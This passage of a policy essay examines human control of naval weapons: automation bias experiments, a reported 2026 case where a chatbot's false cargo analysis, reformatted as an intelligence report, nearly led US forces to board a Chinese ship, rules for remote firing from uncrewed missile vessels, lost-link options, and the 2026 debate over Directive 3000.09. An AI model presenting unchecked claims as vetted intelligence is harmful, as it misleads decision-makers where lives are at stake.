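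The secrecy also causes problems inside the Navy. Some of the aviators' accounts appeared on social media, and investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw no accountability and no action to prevent another shootdown. Other captains can read in the report what Hodges got wrong, but not how the Navy treats a captain who makes an error like his. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, did publicly accept some of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the group.

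### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

Whereas the Gettysburg crew lacked information that working equipment would have given them, the 2026 case involved false information from a chatbot. CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026. According to the summary in Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, a false intelligence report produced with the help of AI nearly led US forces to intercept and board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran.

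The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The resulting report claimed that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

The fullest summary of CNN's story comes from an openly hostile newsletter, so its details need some caution. Brittiney V (2026), in *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, writes that the chatbot based its conclusion on a combination of public shipping data and secret intercepted communications. The analyst then used AI again to format this conclusion as a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command. The newsletter's headline claims that the United States "almost struck" the ship, but the text describes preparations for a boarding.

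Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials checked the report and found that the claim about the cargo was false, and the military called the operation off. One anonymous source told CNN that the mistake "almost started a war", but a boarding could also have ended with sailors opening the containers and finding nothing of interest.

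Officials have neither confirmed nor publicly disputed the account, and neither the Pentagon nor the analyst's command commented. CNN's sources did not identify the ship or its actual cargo. They also did not name the chatbot, so it is hard to tell whether a better one would have avoided the error. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says false answers are a particular problem with older, lower-end chatbots.

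The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. An officer who reads "a chatbot thinks this ship may be carrying nuclear components" will probably ask for more evidence. Formatting the same claim as a standard report added no evidence, but it removed the main sign that the claim was weak and made it look as if trained analysts had already checked it.

It also made the later approvals less useful. If four officers each have an even chance of spotting a false claim and check it independently, it gets past all of them only one time in 16. But if all four read the same finished report and none of them looks at the manifest, they are likely to miss the same thing, so four approvals give little more protection than one.

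### How readily people follow a machine

Experiments have found both kinds of error. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with instruments that were always correct. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually correct. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65 per cent of the time.

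The students who missed events resemble the new watch on Gettysburg, who saw no friendly label and concluded that there was no friendly aircraft. Those who followed bad advice resemble the analyst. But the students had accurate instruments, while the IFF display on Gettysburg was faulty. To notice the fault, the crew would have had to compare the display with other evidence, such as the jets' speed or the carrier's landing schedule.

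A much larger experiment used a task closer to a warship's. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some of them advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

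If the same pattern holds in navies, a short introductory course on AI could make officers more likely to accept an AI's mistakes. They would need enough training to learn when a particular system fails. Describing the adviser as competent had an effect here, but telling teams how accurate the AI was had no detectable effect in the much smaller war game about a carrier group near Taiwan.

Both experiments tested civilians who were in no danger, and neither reproduced a watch team, whose members can correct each other. A trained crew might do better because of that teamwork, or worse because of fatigue and fear. The Vincennes crew made the opposite mistake, believing each other over a computer that was right, so a navy can't solve the problem just by telling its officers to trust machines less.

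### What a person can check before a launch

The two American cases differ most in how much time people had to find the error. Preparing to board a ship takes long enough for someone to reread a report, and commanders can recall aircraft already in flight. Gettysburg's crew had a minute or two before the first launch and 40 seconds before the second. The person who discovered that the cargo claim was false also had a different job from the analyst who made it, whereas everyone advising Hodges relied on the same faulty picture.

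The discovery of the false claim is some evidence that human approval works, but it came very late. This case also can't show how often such errors get through, because if nobody questions a false report, the operation based on it might never become news.

In one of the Patriot accidents of 2003, a false identification by a machine did lead to a missile launch. A battery guarding an airbase in Kuwait misidentified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. American investigators thought the jet's IFF was probably not working. Shukla points out that nobody expected that kind of missile in the area, and that a deliberate pause might have let the system or its operators correct the mistake. A human made the final decision, as on Gettysburg, but the software had already classified the jet as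 a weapon that leaves operators almost no time to question the identification.

A navy that keeps the final decision with an officer therefore also has to decide what that officer sees. If the display on Gettysburg had marked the IFF as unreliable, the new watch would have known that a missing reply meant little. The report on the Chinese ship needed to show that its central claim came from a chatbot and that nobody had checked it against the manifest. Both changes would give the officer better information about where a label came from and how likely it is to be wrong, without requiring better judgement.

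Labels of this kind would help much less if the officer had only seconds to read them. Suppose the false cargo report had led somebody to enter the Chinese ship as hostile in a destroyer's combat system during a war. The officer approving a missile would see a ship marked hostile, with a range and a bearing, and might have no practical way to trace that marking to an analyst in Hawaii. Somebody would have to check the claim before it entered the system, perhaps days earlier, because the officer's approval at launch could not make up for skipping that check.

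## Uncrewed ships that carry missiles: remote command and lost links

The officers who fired on the two Super Hornets were aboard the ship that launched the missiles. When a vessel has no crew, whoever decides to fire has to send the order from another ship or from land, over a radio link that an enemy can jam. The public first saw such a vessel fire in September 2021, when the Pentagon released a video of an SM-6 missile leaving a container on the deck of the experimental ship Ranger.

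### Ranger's missile

Janes reported that Ranger, a 59-metre converted supply ship, probably launched its SM-6 missile in late 2020, months before video of the launch appeared. The SM-6 can hit aircraft, missiles, ships and targets on land, and Ranger's launcher holds four of them. TWZ's *Video of Ghost Fleet Ship Firing an SM-6 Missile* explains that such a vessel would not need to find its own targets, because warships, aircraft and satellites could find them and pass on the details.

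Neither account identifies who gave the order to fire or which link carried it. Ranger could also sail with people aboard, so the video does not prove that anyone fired the missile remotely. The video is good evidence that a launcher in a container works on a small ship, but it provides very little evidence about command.

In an April 2021 test, by contrast, crewed and uncrewed systems together tracked a target far over the horizon, and the crewed destroyer USS John Finn fired an SM-6 at it, according to the U.S. Navy's *Battle Problem missile launch integrates manned, unmanned systems* (2021). In that arrangement, the crew could lose contact with every uncrewed craft and still control their own missiles.

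The Arms Control Association reports that the defence act for 2021 barred the Navy from installing lethal weapons on its large uncrewed vessels until the Secretary of Defense had met a condition. The association attributes the ban to concern in Congress that no officers would be aboard to oversee the vessels in combat. If Janes has the date right, Ranger fired its missile just before the act became law on 1 January 2021.

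### The remote operator rule

The Navy put its own limit in writing in March 2023, in its budget request for the following year. The passage concerns the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel, or LUSV, a planned ship of 1,000 to 2,000 tons that might carry 16 to 32 missile tubes. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2023) reproduces the text, which contains three restrictions:

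- The vessel cannot engage a target by itself or carry out the whole sequence from detection to engagement.
- It cannot activate, deactivate or fire a payload "without the deliberate action of a remote, off-hull human operator".
- It will have no components that would allow anyone to fire from on board.

The last restriction is the strongest because engineers can change a software rule with an update, but they would have to fit new equipment to get around a missing component. Neither a software fault on the vessel nor an enemy who climbed aboard could launch a missile. The remaining danger is that a mistaken officer or an intruder at the other end of the link could still send a valid order.

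Everything on the vessel except missile launch can be automatic. The Navy wanted it to cross oceans, plan its route, run its engines and avoid collisions without help. The budget text uses "in the loop" for an operator who watches or controls the vessel almost continuously, and "on the loop" for one the vessel alerts when it needs attention. Both terms describe supervision of the voyage, so an operator could be on the loop for navigation and still have to fire every missile personally.

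The LUSV rule is stricter than the Navy's practice on ships with crews, where captains can set Aegis and Phalanx to fire automatically. Read literally, it would also stop a defensive gun on an uncrewed ship from firing by itself. The difference is sensible because nobody aboard an uncrewed ship could turn a key to stop a mistaken launch, and the link may be down.

The word "deactivate" is harder to explain. If an operator switched the launcher on and then lost contact, the vessel apparently could not switch it off. The vessel still could not fire, but a navy would probably prefer a launcher that makes itself safe.

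### Whether the rule survived

In 2025 the Navy merged the LUSV programme with one for a smaller vessel to create the Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC). In March 2026 it replaced MASC with a "marketplace", in which companies bring vessels they have already developed to sea trials and the Navy buys or leases the ones it wants.

The part of the rule about where people sit did carry over. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) reprints the July 2025 request to industry for MASC. Under that request, the vessel would be controlled from a station ashore or on another vessel, and should be able to continue its mission safely after losing contact with that station. According to TWZ's *Navy’s Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again*, the features the Navy asked for in 2026 included five days of planned manoeuvres without communications and an emergency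 stop that lets a remote operator shut down the engines and leave the vessel adrift.

None of these passages repeats the sentence about the deliberate action of a remote operator, but that is only weak evidence that the Navy has abandoned it. The requests are about hulls, engines and navigation. Other programmes develop the containers that go on deck, and a rule about firing would belong in those programmes' documents. MASC's first payloads were also to be sensors and electronic equipment, which need no such rule.

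HigherGov's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vehicles (MUSVs)*, a commercial summary of the 2026 budget, describes operators as in or on the loop "as required". The phrase does not indicate a change either, though it sounds looser than the LUSV text. The Navy had already described its medium vessel in much the same way in 2023, when the strict rule for the large one was in force.

Whether the operator rule applied only to the LUSV matters more now than it did in 2023. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Plans 47 MUSV Drone Ships Through 2031 for Indo-Pacific* reports that the Navy's May 2026 shipbuilding plan includes strike among the missions of the medium vessel, which in 2023 was meant to start with sensors. In the same month, the U.S. Navy (2026) chose seven companies' entries for trials at sea. If the rule applied only to the LUSV, it covered a ship the Navy no longer plans to build. Directive 3000.09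 would not replace the rule, because it does not prohibit weapons that select their own targets.

### Two people who could be captain

Late in 2023, the uncrewed vessels Ranger, Mariner, Sea Hunter and Sea Hawk spent several months in the western Pacific, with port calls in Japan, Guam and Australia. In *The Warship's Remote Operator*, Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024) use the voyages to ask who commands an uncrewed ship. Both are Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity.

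Researchers tried several ways of controlling the vessels, some from an operations centre in Port Hueneme, California, and some from another Navy ship in the region. Ranger and Mariner each reportedly also carried a civilian master mariner, qualified to captain a merchant ship of any size. The civilian crews had orders to observe and interfere only if absolutely necessary. According to news reports, the Navy's uncrewed vessels also had a large red button that stops the ship and gives the person aboard manual control within seconds.

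A naval officer thousands of miles away could command the ship, and a civilian on the bridge could take control from that officer at any moment. This is a sensible precaution in peacetime, but in a war it could affect whether the ship may lawfully fight.

### What makes a ship a warship

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship in four parts, most of which are difficult to apply to an uncrewed vessel. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* explains that the United States has not joined the convention but accepts many of its provisions as customary law.

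| Article 29 requires | How an uncrewed vessel might comply | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A ship belonging to a state's armed forces | The navy owns it | Whether a craft with no crew is a ship at all |
| External marks that show its nationality | Paint and a flag | Very little |
| Command by a commissioned officer | An officer commands it from another ship or from land | Whether command over a radio link is enough |
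| A crew under armed forces discipline | Sailors operate it remotely | Whether a ship is "manned" with nobody aboard |

The United States accepts both remote command and remote crewing. The US *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, last updated in March 2022, states that there "is no requirement the commanding officer or crew be physically on board".

Cheema and Sarandinaki defend this view by tracing the definition to Convention VII, on converting merchant ships into warships, which governments agreed at The Hague in 1907 alongside the rules on mines. European powers had given up privateering in 1856, and a government that armed merchant ships could in effect revive it. In 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, two Russian steamers passed through the Turkish straits as merchant ships, then raised the naval flag and began stopping neutral vessels in the Red Sea.

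Articles 3 and 4 of the convention required a commissioned commander and a crew under military discipline. Cheema and Sarandinaki argue that these rules were meant to put the ship under state oversight, not to ensure that people were aboard. A remote officer whom the navy can court-martial would serve that purpose as well.

Critics of this reading can point out that a ship "manned by a crew" most naturally means one with people on it, and that ships traditionally had crews because somebody had to keep a lookout and avoid collisions. Some commentators would rather create a new legal category for uncrewed craft. They worry, among other things, that treating these craft as vessels subjects them to old rules, such as those on lights, and that designers might then build them to fall outside the definition.

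The argument from purpose seems stronger for a vessel under working remote control. Nobody in 1907 could have meant to exclude remote crews, and an officer who can steer the ship, watch through its cameras and fire its missiles controls it about as well as one on the bridge. The 1907 convention is less helpful once contact is lost, because its first article also requires the state to have "immediate control" of the converted ship, and a navy hardly has that over a vessel it hasn't heard from in four days.

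Cheema and Sarandinaki treat whoever the state appoints as the master of a vessel that runs entirely on its own software. That person answers for what happens, like the captain of a crewed ship that runs aground. This keeps somebody responsible, but it makes the test very easy to pass, because a navy could appoint an officer who has no practical way to affect what the vessel does. Elish warned about this kind of arrangement.

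### Why the status matters

In wartime, only warships may exercise belligerent rights. There is no official list of these rights, but lawyers generally include attacking the enemy, stopping and searching merchant ships, laying mines and enforcing a blockade. The law restricts them to warships so that a state is responsible for each use, the people exercising them are lawful combatants under discipline, and other ships can tell who is entitled to stop them.

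A naval vessel under a civilian master is usually an auxiliary, like the tankers that refuel American warships. It is immune from other states' authorities in peacetime. An enemy may attack it in war, but it may only support the fighting. Traditionally, a navy that wanted to attack with such a ship would first commission it as a warship and replace the civilian master with a naval officer.

Ranger's missile launch was a test, so none of this applied. If Ranger had sailed into a war with a civilian master and a loaded launcher, the Navy could have argued that a remote officer was in command. Cheema and Sarandinaki think the red button would have weakened that argument, because the civilian could override the officer.

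The Navy may face the same problem again, because the 2026 marketplace invites companies to offer vessels that a contractor both owns and operates. This arrangement would suit a vessel carrying a container of sensors or spare parts, but one carrying missiles would have trouble meeting three of the four parts of Article 29. Congress, by contrast, has required MASC vessels to be built without support systems for a crew, which would leave no place for a civilian master. However, the clause names MASC specifically, and the Navy replaced that programme three months later.

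Cheema and Sarandinaki note that states have wide latitude to use military devices that are not warships. A torpedo does not have to be a warship, and an uncrewed boat full of explosives can reasonably be treated as a weapon that another unit has launched. The legal question is harder for a vessel that fires missiles, returns to port and reloads, because it does the work of a warship.

### Who fires in practice

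Ukraine has the most combat experience with uncrewed boats and has used explosive ones to sink several Russian warships in the Black Sea since 2022. An operator ashore watches through the boat's camera, chooses a ship and steers the boat into it. Ukraine later fitted some boats with air defence missiles. Its military intelligence agency said that one of them shot down a Russian helicopter on 31 December 2024, and that others shot down fighter jets in May 2025. An operator also controls these boats remotely and chooses which aircraft to attack. After launch, the missile steers itself towards the aircraft's heat.

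Ukraine also had a link fail during an attack in September 2022, when explosive craft approaching the Russian fleet at Sevastopol lost their connection to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network. The service was not active off Crimea, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a request to turn it on. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, the craft washed ashore without doing any harm. The attack failed because of a private company's decision about its own network.

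American practice is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 the carrier group led by USS Theodore Roosevelt deployed with an uncrewed vessel, as Hung Cao, the acting Navy Secretary, announced on the 14th. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) and Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* both report it as a first. The Navy has not disclosed which vessel it is or what it carries, though Cao's remark "Imagine having more guns out there" suggests he would like it to carry weapons. If it has missiles and the 2023 rule still holds, someone on one of the group's crewed ships or ashore would have to fire them.

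Britain is planning an uncrewed missile vessel, the Type 91, to add to the missiles its crewed warships carry. The Royal Navy will have to decide whether the officer who fires the Type 91's missiles should be on a nearby ship, which an enemy can sink, or at a headquarters on land, which depends on a longer communications link.

### How a link fails

Line-of-sight radio is limited by the same horizon that hides low-flying missiles. With one antenna 30 metres above the sea and the other at 15 metres, the radar range formula gives a limit of about 38 km, or 21 nautical miles. An uncrewed vessel farther away needs a relay. An aircraft at 3,000 metres would extend the distance to about 240 km, and a satellite can cover an ocean.

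Losing the satellite relay would be a much more serious problem than signal delay. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a satellite at 36,000 km and back down, so an operator sees the result of an order in roughly half a second. That delay would matter little even to a captain with nine seconds to respond to a ballistic missile. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, warned in October 2026 against assuming that Ukraine's success with uncrewed systems on land would transfer to operations across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific.

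Suppose that during a war, an uncrewed vessel carrying two SM-6s and two Tomahawk land-attack missiles is sailing 60 nautical miles ahead of the destroyer that controls it. The vessel then loses contact with the destroyer. The destroyer may have sunk, an enemy may be jamming the satellite link, or the destroyer's captain may have stopped transmitting to avoid detection.

An uncrewed ship that loses contact has no direct way to tell why, and deliberate radio silence is a routine cause. The Navy's 2026 requirements include the ability to stop all radio transmissions on command and keep operating. Any instruction for what the ship should do when it loses contact therefore has to be safe to follow when nothing is wrong.

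### Holding fire

Under the 2023 rule, the missiles on this vessel stay in their tubes, so a software error cannot cause them to kill anyone. The vessel also has no crew at risk.

With no crew aboard, holding fire risks much less than it did on USS Stark. If the attacker threatens only an empty ship, waiting endangers no one, and a commander who counted only lives would never let the ship fire to defend itself. According to Army Recognition's figures, the planned fleet of 47 vessels would cost $3.11 billion, or about $66 million each. Losing one would be expensive, but few people would risk shooting down an airliner to prevent that.

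Holding fire is more dangerous if the vessel is guarding a ship with people on it. Its two SM-6s might stop a missile heading for the destroyer, and many sailors could die if it doesn't fire them.

Holding fire when links are lost also gives an enemy a reason to jam them. If each of the 47 vessels carried one four-missile launcher, the fleet would have 188 missiles, about as many as two American destroyers can hold. An enemy who blocked the links would keep the fleet from firing any of them for as long as the jamming lasted, without having to sink a ship.

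### Returning home

An uncrewed ship that has been out of contact for a long time could turn back. This would keep it from entering a neutral port or being captured by an enemy, without anyone having to rely on its software to judge targets.

Long distances complicate sending a vessel home when it loses its link. The Navy asks for a range of at least 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, which is 100 hours of sailing. Caudle's 5,000 miles would take 200 hours at that speed and need twice the fuel, although a slower vessel would go farther on the same tank. In the western Pacific, "home" would usually have to be a meeting point where a friendly ship could find the vessel. An enemy could follow it there if it always took the most direct route.

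An enemy who jams the link also gains more if the vessel turns back than if it only holds fire. Even if the link comes back in an hour, a vessel that nobody redirects in time could retreat for a day and need about another day to return. Stopping would be worse, because the remote emergency stop leaves a vessel adrift, and a drifting ship with nobody aboard is easy to tow away. In 2022 Iranian forces twice seized small American sailing drones at sea and released them after US warships arrived. A vessel with four missiles would be a more attractive target, and in a war there might be no warship close enough to get it back.

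### Passing control to another ship

If the destroyer controlling an uncrewed ship sinks, the natural solution is for another warship to take over. That warship needs a compatible control station, the right encryption keys, and an officer with authority to fire. Its crew also needs to know where the uncrewed ship is and what orders it has already received.

The vessel must take orders from only one ship at a time. One way to arrange this is a time limit. After ten minutes without contact from the destroyer, the vessel accepts commands from a cruiser named in its orders and rejects the destroyer's until the cruiser hands control back. The wait is risky because an anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 180 km in ten minutes, but a shorter limit would pass control back and forth whenever the destroyer briefly lost contact.

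Reconnecting is also risky because the destroyer's captain may not know that control has changed. The captain could order the vessel to hold fire and believe that the order took effect. The vessel would have to report that it had rejected the order and identify the ship now in control. The shootdown by USS Gettysburg began when two ships had different information about which friendly aircraft were still flying, and a badly managed handover could cause the same confusion about who controls a launcher.

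Extra controllers help most when their links are independent. If three controlling ships can each reach the uncrewed vessel 80 per cent of the time, and their links fail independently, at least one can reach it 99.2 per cent of the time. If they all use the same satellite and an enemy blocks it 15 per cent of the time, they cannot reach the vessel more than 85 per cent of the time, however many ships there are. Adding a second kind of link, such as an aircraft relay, would therefore help more than adding a fourth ship.

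The officer taking over also has more to watch. The Navy wants a single station to be able to control several vessels, and a working group of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, agreed in 2023 that one master might be responsible for several uncrewed merchant ships. That is reasonable for ships crossing an ocean, but if a cruiser controlling three armed vessels took over three more during an attack, its one tactical action officer would have to oversee all six while defending the cruiser.

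The same working group thought a human master should always have the means to intervene. No system can guarantee this over a radio link, so when nobody can reach the vessel, it must do only what its commander accepted beforehand.

### Firing under prior orders

A commander could also decide in advance what the vessel may fire at if contact is lost, as in Devitt's directive or the mission orders that Brutzman and colleagues designed. This would have been physically impossible on the LUSV because the 2023 rule excluded the firing components. A navy that wanted the option would have to install them.

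Orders given in advance can differ widely in how much they leave the vessel to decide. An officer might order it to fire both Tomahawks at a particular radar station at 4 a.m., in which case the officer has chosen the target and the vessel only has to launch on time. The order might instead allow it to attack any enemy warship it finds. The vessel then has to identify the ship itself, with all the difficulties that led officers to distrust the anti-ship Tomahawk.

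Even the simpler order must specify what the vessel does if it loses the link. If the officer writes "fire at 4 a.m. unless I cancel", a vessel that loses the link will launch even if a ceasefire begins at 3 a.m. If the order is "fire at 4 a.m. only if I confirm", it will hold fire. British ballistic missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the Prime Minister in case the government has been destroyed. A captain opens it only after trying to establish that this has happened, whereas an uncrewed vessel would act on the loss of contact alone.

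Ordinary faults would often test such an order. In a hypothetical fleet, suppose 47 vessels each spend 150 days a year at sea and lose contact for a long period once every 100 days at sea because of storms, broken antennas or software errors. The fleet would have about 70 long silences a year with no enemy involved. A navy could not safely leave such an order active in peacetime, and even in wartime it would want the order to expire after a few hours.

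The link carries targeting data as well as launch permission. As TWZ pointed out about Ranger, a simple missile vessel relies on other ships and aircraft to find its targets. If the link fails, the vessel may still have authority to fire its two SM-6s in defense of the destroyer, but it cannot locate the incoming missile unless it has a good radar of its own, which would make it more expensive and easier to detect. The Tomahawks, by contrast, need only the coordinates of a fixed target.

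Orders given in advance are therefore easiest to carry out for strikes on land, where a mistaken launch would do the most political damage, and hardest against incoming missiles, where the case for automatic fire is strongest.

### Combining the responses

| Response | Risk of a wrongful launch | What an enemy gains by jamming | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Almost none | The missiles are silent until the link returns | Peacetime, crises and short silences |
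| Return home | Almost none | The missiles leave the area for days | Long silences, when someone might capture the vessel |
| Pass control | About the same as before, if the handover works | Little, if the new ship uses a different link | Loss of the controlling ship |
| Fire under prior orders | Grows as the orders get older and broader | Little against fixed targets | Wartime strikes already approved, or incoming missiles if the vessel has its own radar |

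A navy can combine these responses. The vessel in the example could hold fire as soon as it lost contact, accept orders from the cruiser after ten minutes, and head for a meeting point after twelve hours if neither ship had made contact. The vessel would never have to choose a target. This approach would reduce firepower somewhat in a war with heavy jamming. The size of the loss depends on how well the backup links work, which the Navy could measure in exercises before deciding whether to let any vessel fire without human orders.

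Losing the link may also affect the vessel's status as a warship. Cheema and Sarandinaki describe the American view as resting on the navy's ability to control or operate the vessel remotely, which it cannot do during those twelve hours. But it would be odd if a ship stopped being a warship whenever a satellite failed. Benson was still in command of USS Fitzgerald while he was asleep, and an appointed officer can likewise remain in command of a vessel that is temporarily out of reach. This argument works well for a vessel that is waiting or sailing to a meeting point, but it is less convincing for one that launches a missile while out of contact, because the officer could not have stopped the launch and might not learn of it until the link came back.

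## The 2026 dispute over the US directive on autonomous weapons

Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, an uncrewed vessel that could choose and attack targets while out of contact would normally need approval from three senior officials before development, and from three again before the US Navy put it into service. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days, while Congress was considering whether to put parts of the directive into law.

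### What the directive requires

The Pentagon issued the first version of its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012. The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. Its central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government said in 2018 that the term is flexible because the right level of judgment varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

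A person can exercise the judgment the directive requires by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which may then select its own targets. But in June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is wrong if "in the loop" has its usual meaning. After the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Congressional Research Service published *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), which points out that the directive does not require a human in the loop. For example, a captain who sets Aegis to Auto-Special has exercised judgment under the directive but is only on the loop.

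The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, break off, or get an operator's input. If engineers change the software, they must test it again. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which the directive specifies does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. That qualification is sensible because holding fire can also lead to deaths, as it did on USS Stark.

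In addition to the tests, senior officials review the weapon before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, but a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

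Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, called the 2023 text the first major update to the directive since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. The update mostly clarified the procedure. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a new working group but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) said the update did not adequately address the ethical, legal and security risks. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the directive's reviews are, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through them.

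### How it treats weapons at sea

Navies benefit from two exemptions from senior review. The first covers "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems" that select and engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment, for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". It applies to staffed bases and "platforms with onboard personnel", such as warships. Aegis and Phalanx fit this exemption in their automatic modes. The second covers supervised weapons used for "defending operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels".

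The exemption for uncrewed vessels is the broader of the two because it does not require the attack to be urgent or massive. Read literally, it would let a supervised gun on an empty boat fire automatically at a single slow drone without senior review. It is hard to see why an empty boat should have looser rules than a destroyer with 300 people aboard. The Navy's 2023 rule for its large uncrewed vessel was much stricter, since it required a remote operator to fire every weapon.

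Both exemptions cover only "supervised" weapons, which an operator must be able to stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An operator who has lost contact with a vessel cannot stop its gun, so a navy that wanted the gun to keep firing by itself would probably need senior approval.

The word "materiel" limits the directive's exemptions less than it may appear to. The directive leaves the word's definition to a Pentagon dictionary, and a fighter or a patrol boat is equipment even when people are aboard. Nothing in the exemptions clearly restricts the targets to missiles and drones.

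| Weapon and use | Senior review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on a destroyer, firing automatically at a missile | No | It defends a crewed ship under supervision |
| A supervised gun defending an uncrewed vessel | No | The second exemption covers it |
| The same gun, set to fire after contact is lost | Probably yes | Nobody can stop it |
| A missile aimed at a ship that an officer selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
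| A missile sent to find any destroyer of a given class | Yes | An officer has not selected a specific target |
| A naval mine | The directive does not apply | Mines are outside its scope |

The rows on missiles depend on what counts as selecting a target. The directive lets an officer select a "specific target group" instead of a single ship, and gives "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as an example. A class of ship is too general to count. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile would therefore be semi-autonomous if its crew sent it against a flotilla that a satellite was watching, but autonomous if they sent it to find any ship of a certain type.

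Homing missiles that find their target after launch also count as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the selected target. The old anti-ship Tomahawk might have met this condition when the target sighting was fresh, but not when it was an hour old. A reviewer in Washington who approves the missile's design cannot check this condition for each launch, because only the crew knows how old the sighting is.

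The exclusion of mines leaves a larger gap. The directive does not define a mine, and the Navy classes Hammerhead as one even though Hammerhead finds and attacks submarines by itself. The Navy would need senior approval to let an uncrewed submarine with the same sonar and torpedo attack by itself. Mines have their own body of law, but the Hague rules of 1907 do not require anyone to test how well a mine distinguishes one submarine from another.

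### The memorandum of 5 June

Trump's order was part of National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which instructed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the memorandum also requires a review of the directive every year, to keep up with what AI systems can do. Annual review is reasonable for a policy last revised in January 2023. The 90-day deadline is harder to defend because the memorandum also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and deciding which barriers are unnecessary takes time.

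Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent attacks on American forces and on civilians in countries that host them. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to the United States. A navy would be particularly exposed because its ships depend on foreign ports and sail among other countries' merchant ships.

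He asked for answers by 26 June. When NOTUS spoke to him the following week, Hegseth's office had not replied.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the directive's 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less alarmed. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have good reason to avoid weapons that might hit their own side, and captains rejected the Navy's anti-ship Tomahawk, which supports his view. But they did so after training with it, and a shorter test programme would give them less evidence for judging a weapon. Horowitz still thought Congress could usefully write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

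### What Congress proposed

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive without a vote in Congress. The campaign group ARI objected to this in *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), addressed to the two committees that write the annual defence bill. The group wanted a law requiring a human operator to approve each engagement, "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

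ARI's standard would suit an attack on a distant ship, but it would endanger a ship under attack. A crew facing a supersonic missile may have nine seconds to decide, which is not enough for genuine judgment about that missile. Unless the law made an exception for such cases, it would forbid the automatic modes of Aegis and Phalanx, and the crew could die waiting for an operator to approve the shot.

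The Senate Armed Services Committee chose a more flexible rule. On 10 June it finished a draft that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what this would involve:

- operators who can supervise the weapon, with data to monitor it
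- a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

The draft would also put the existing review process into law and forbid the use of AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

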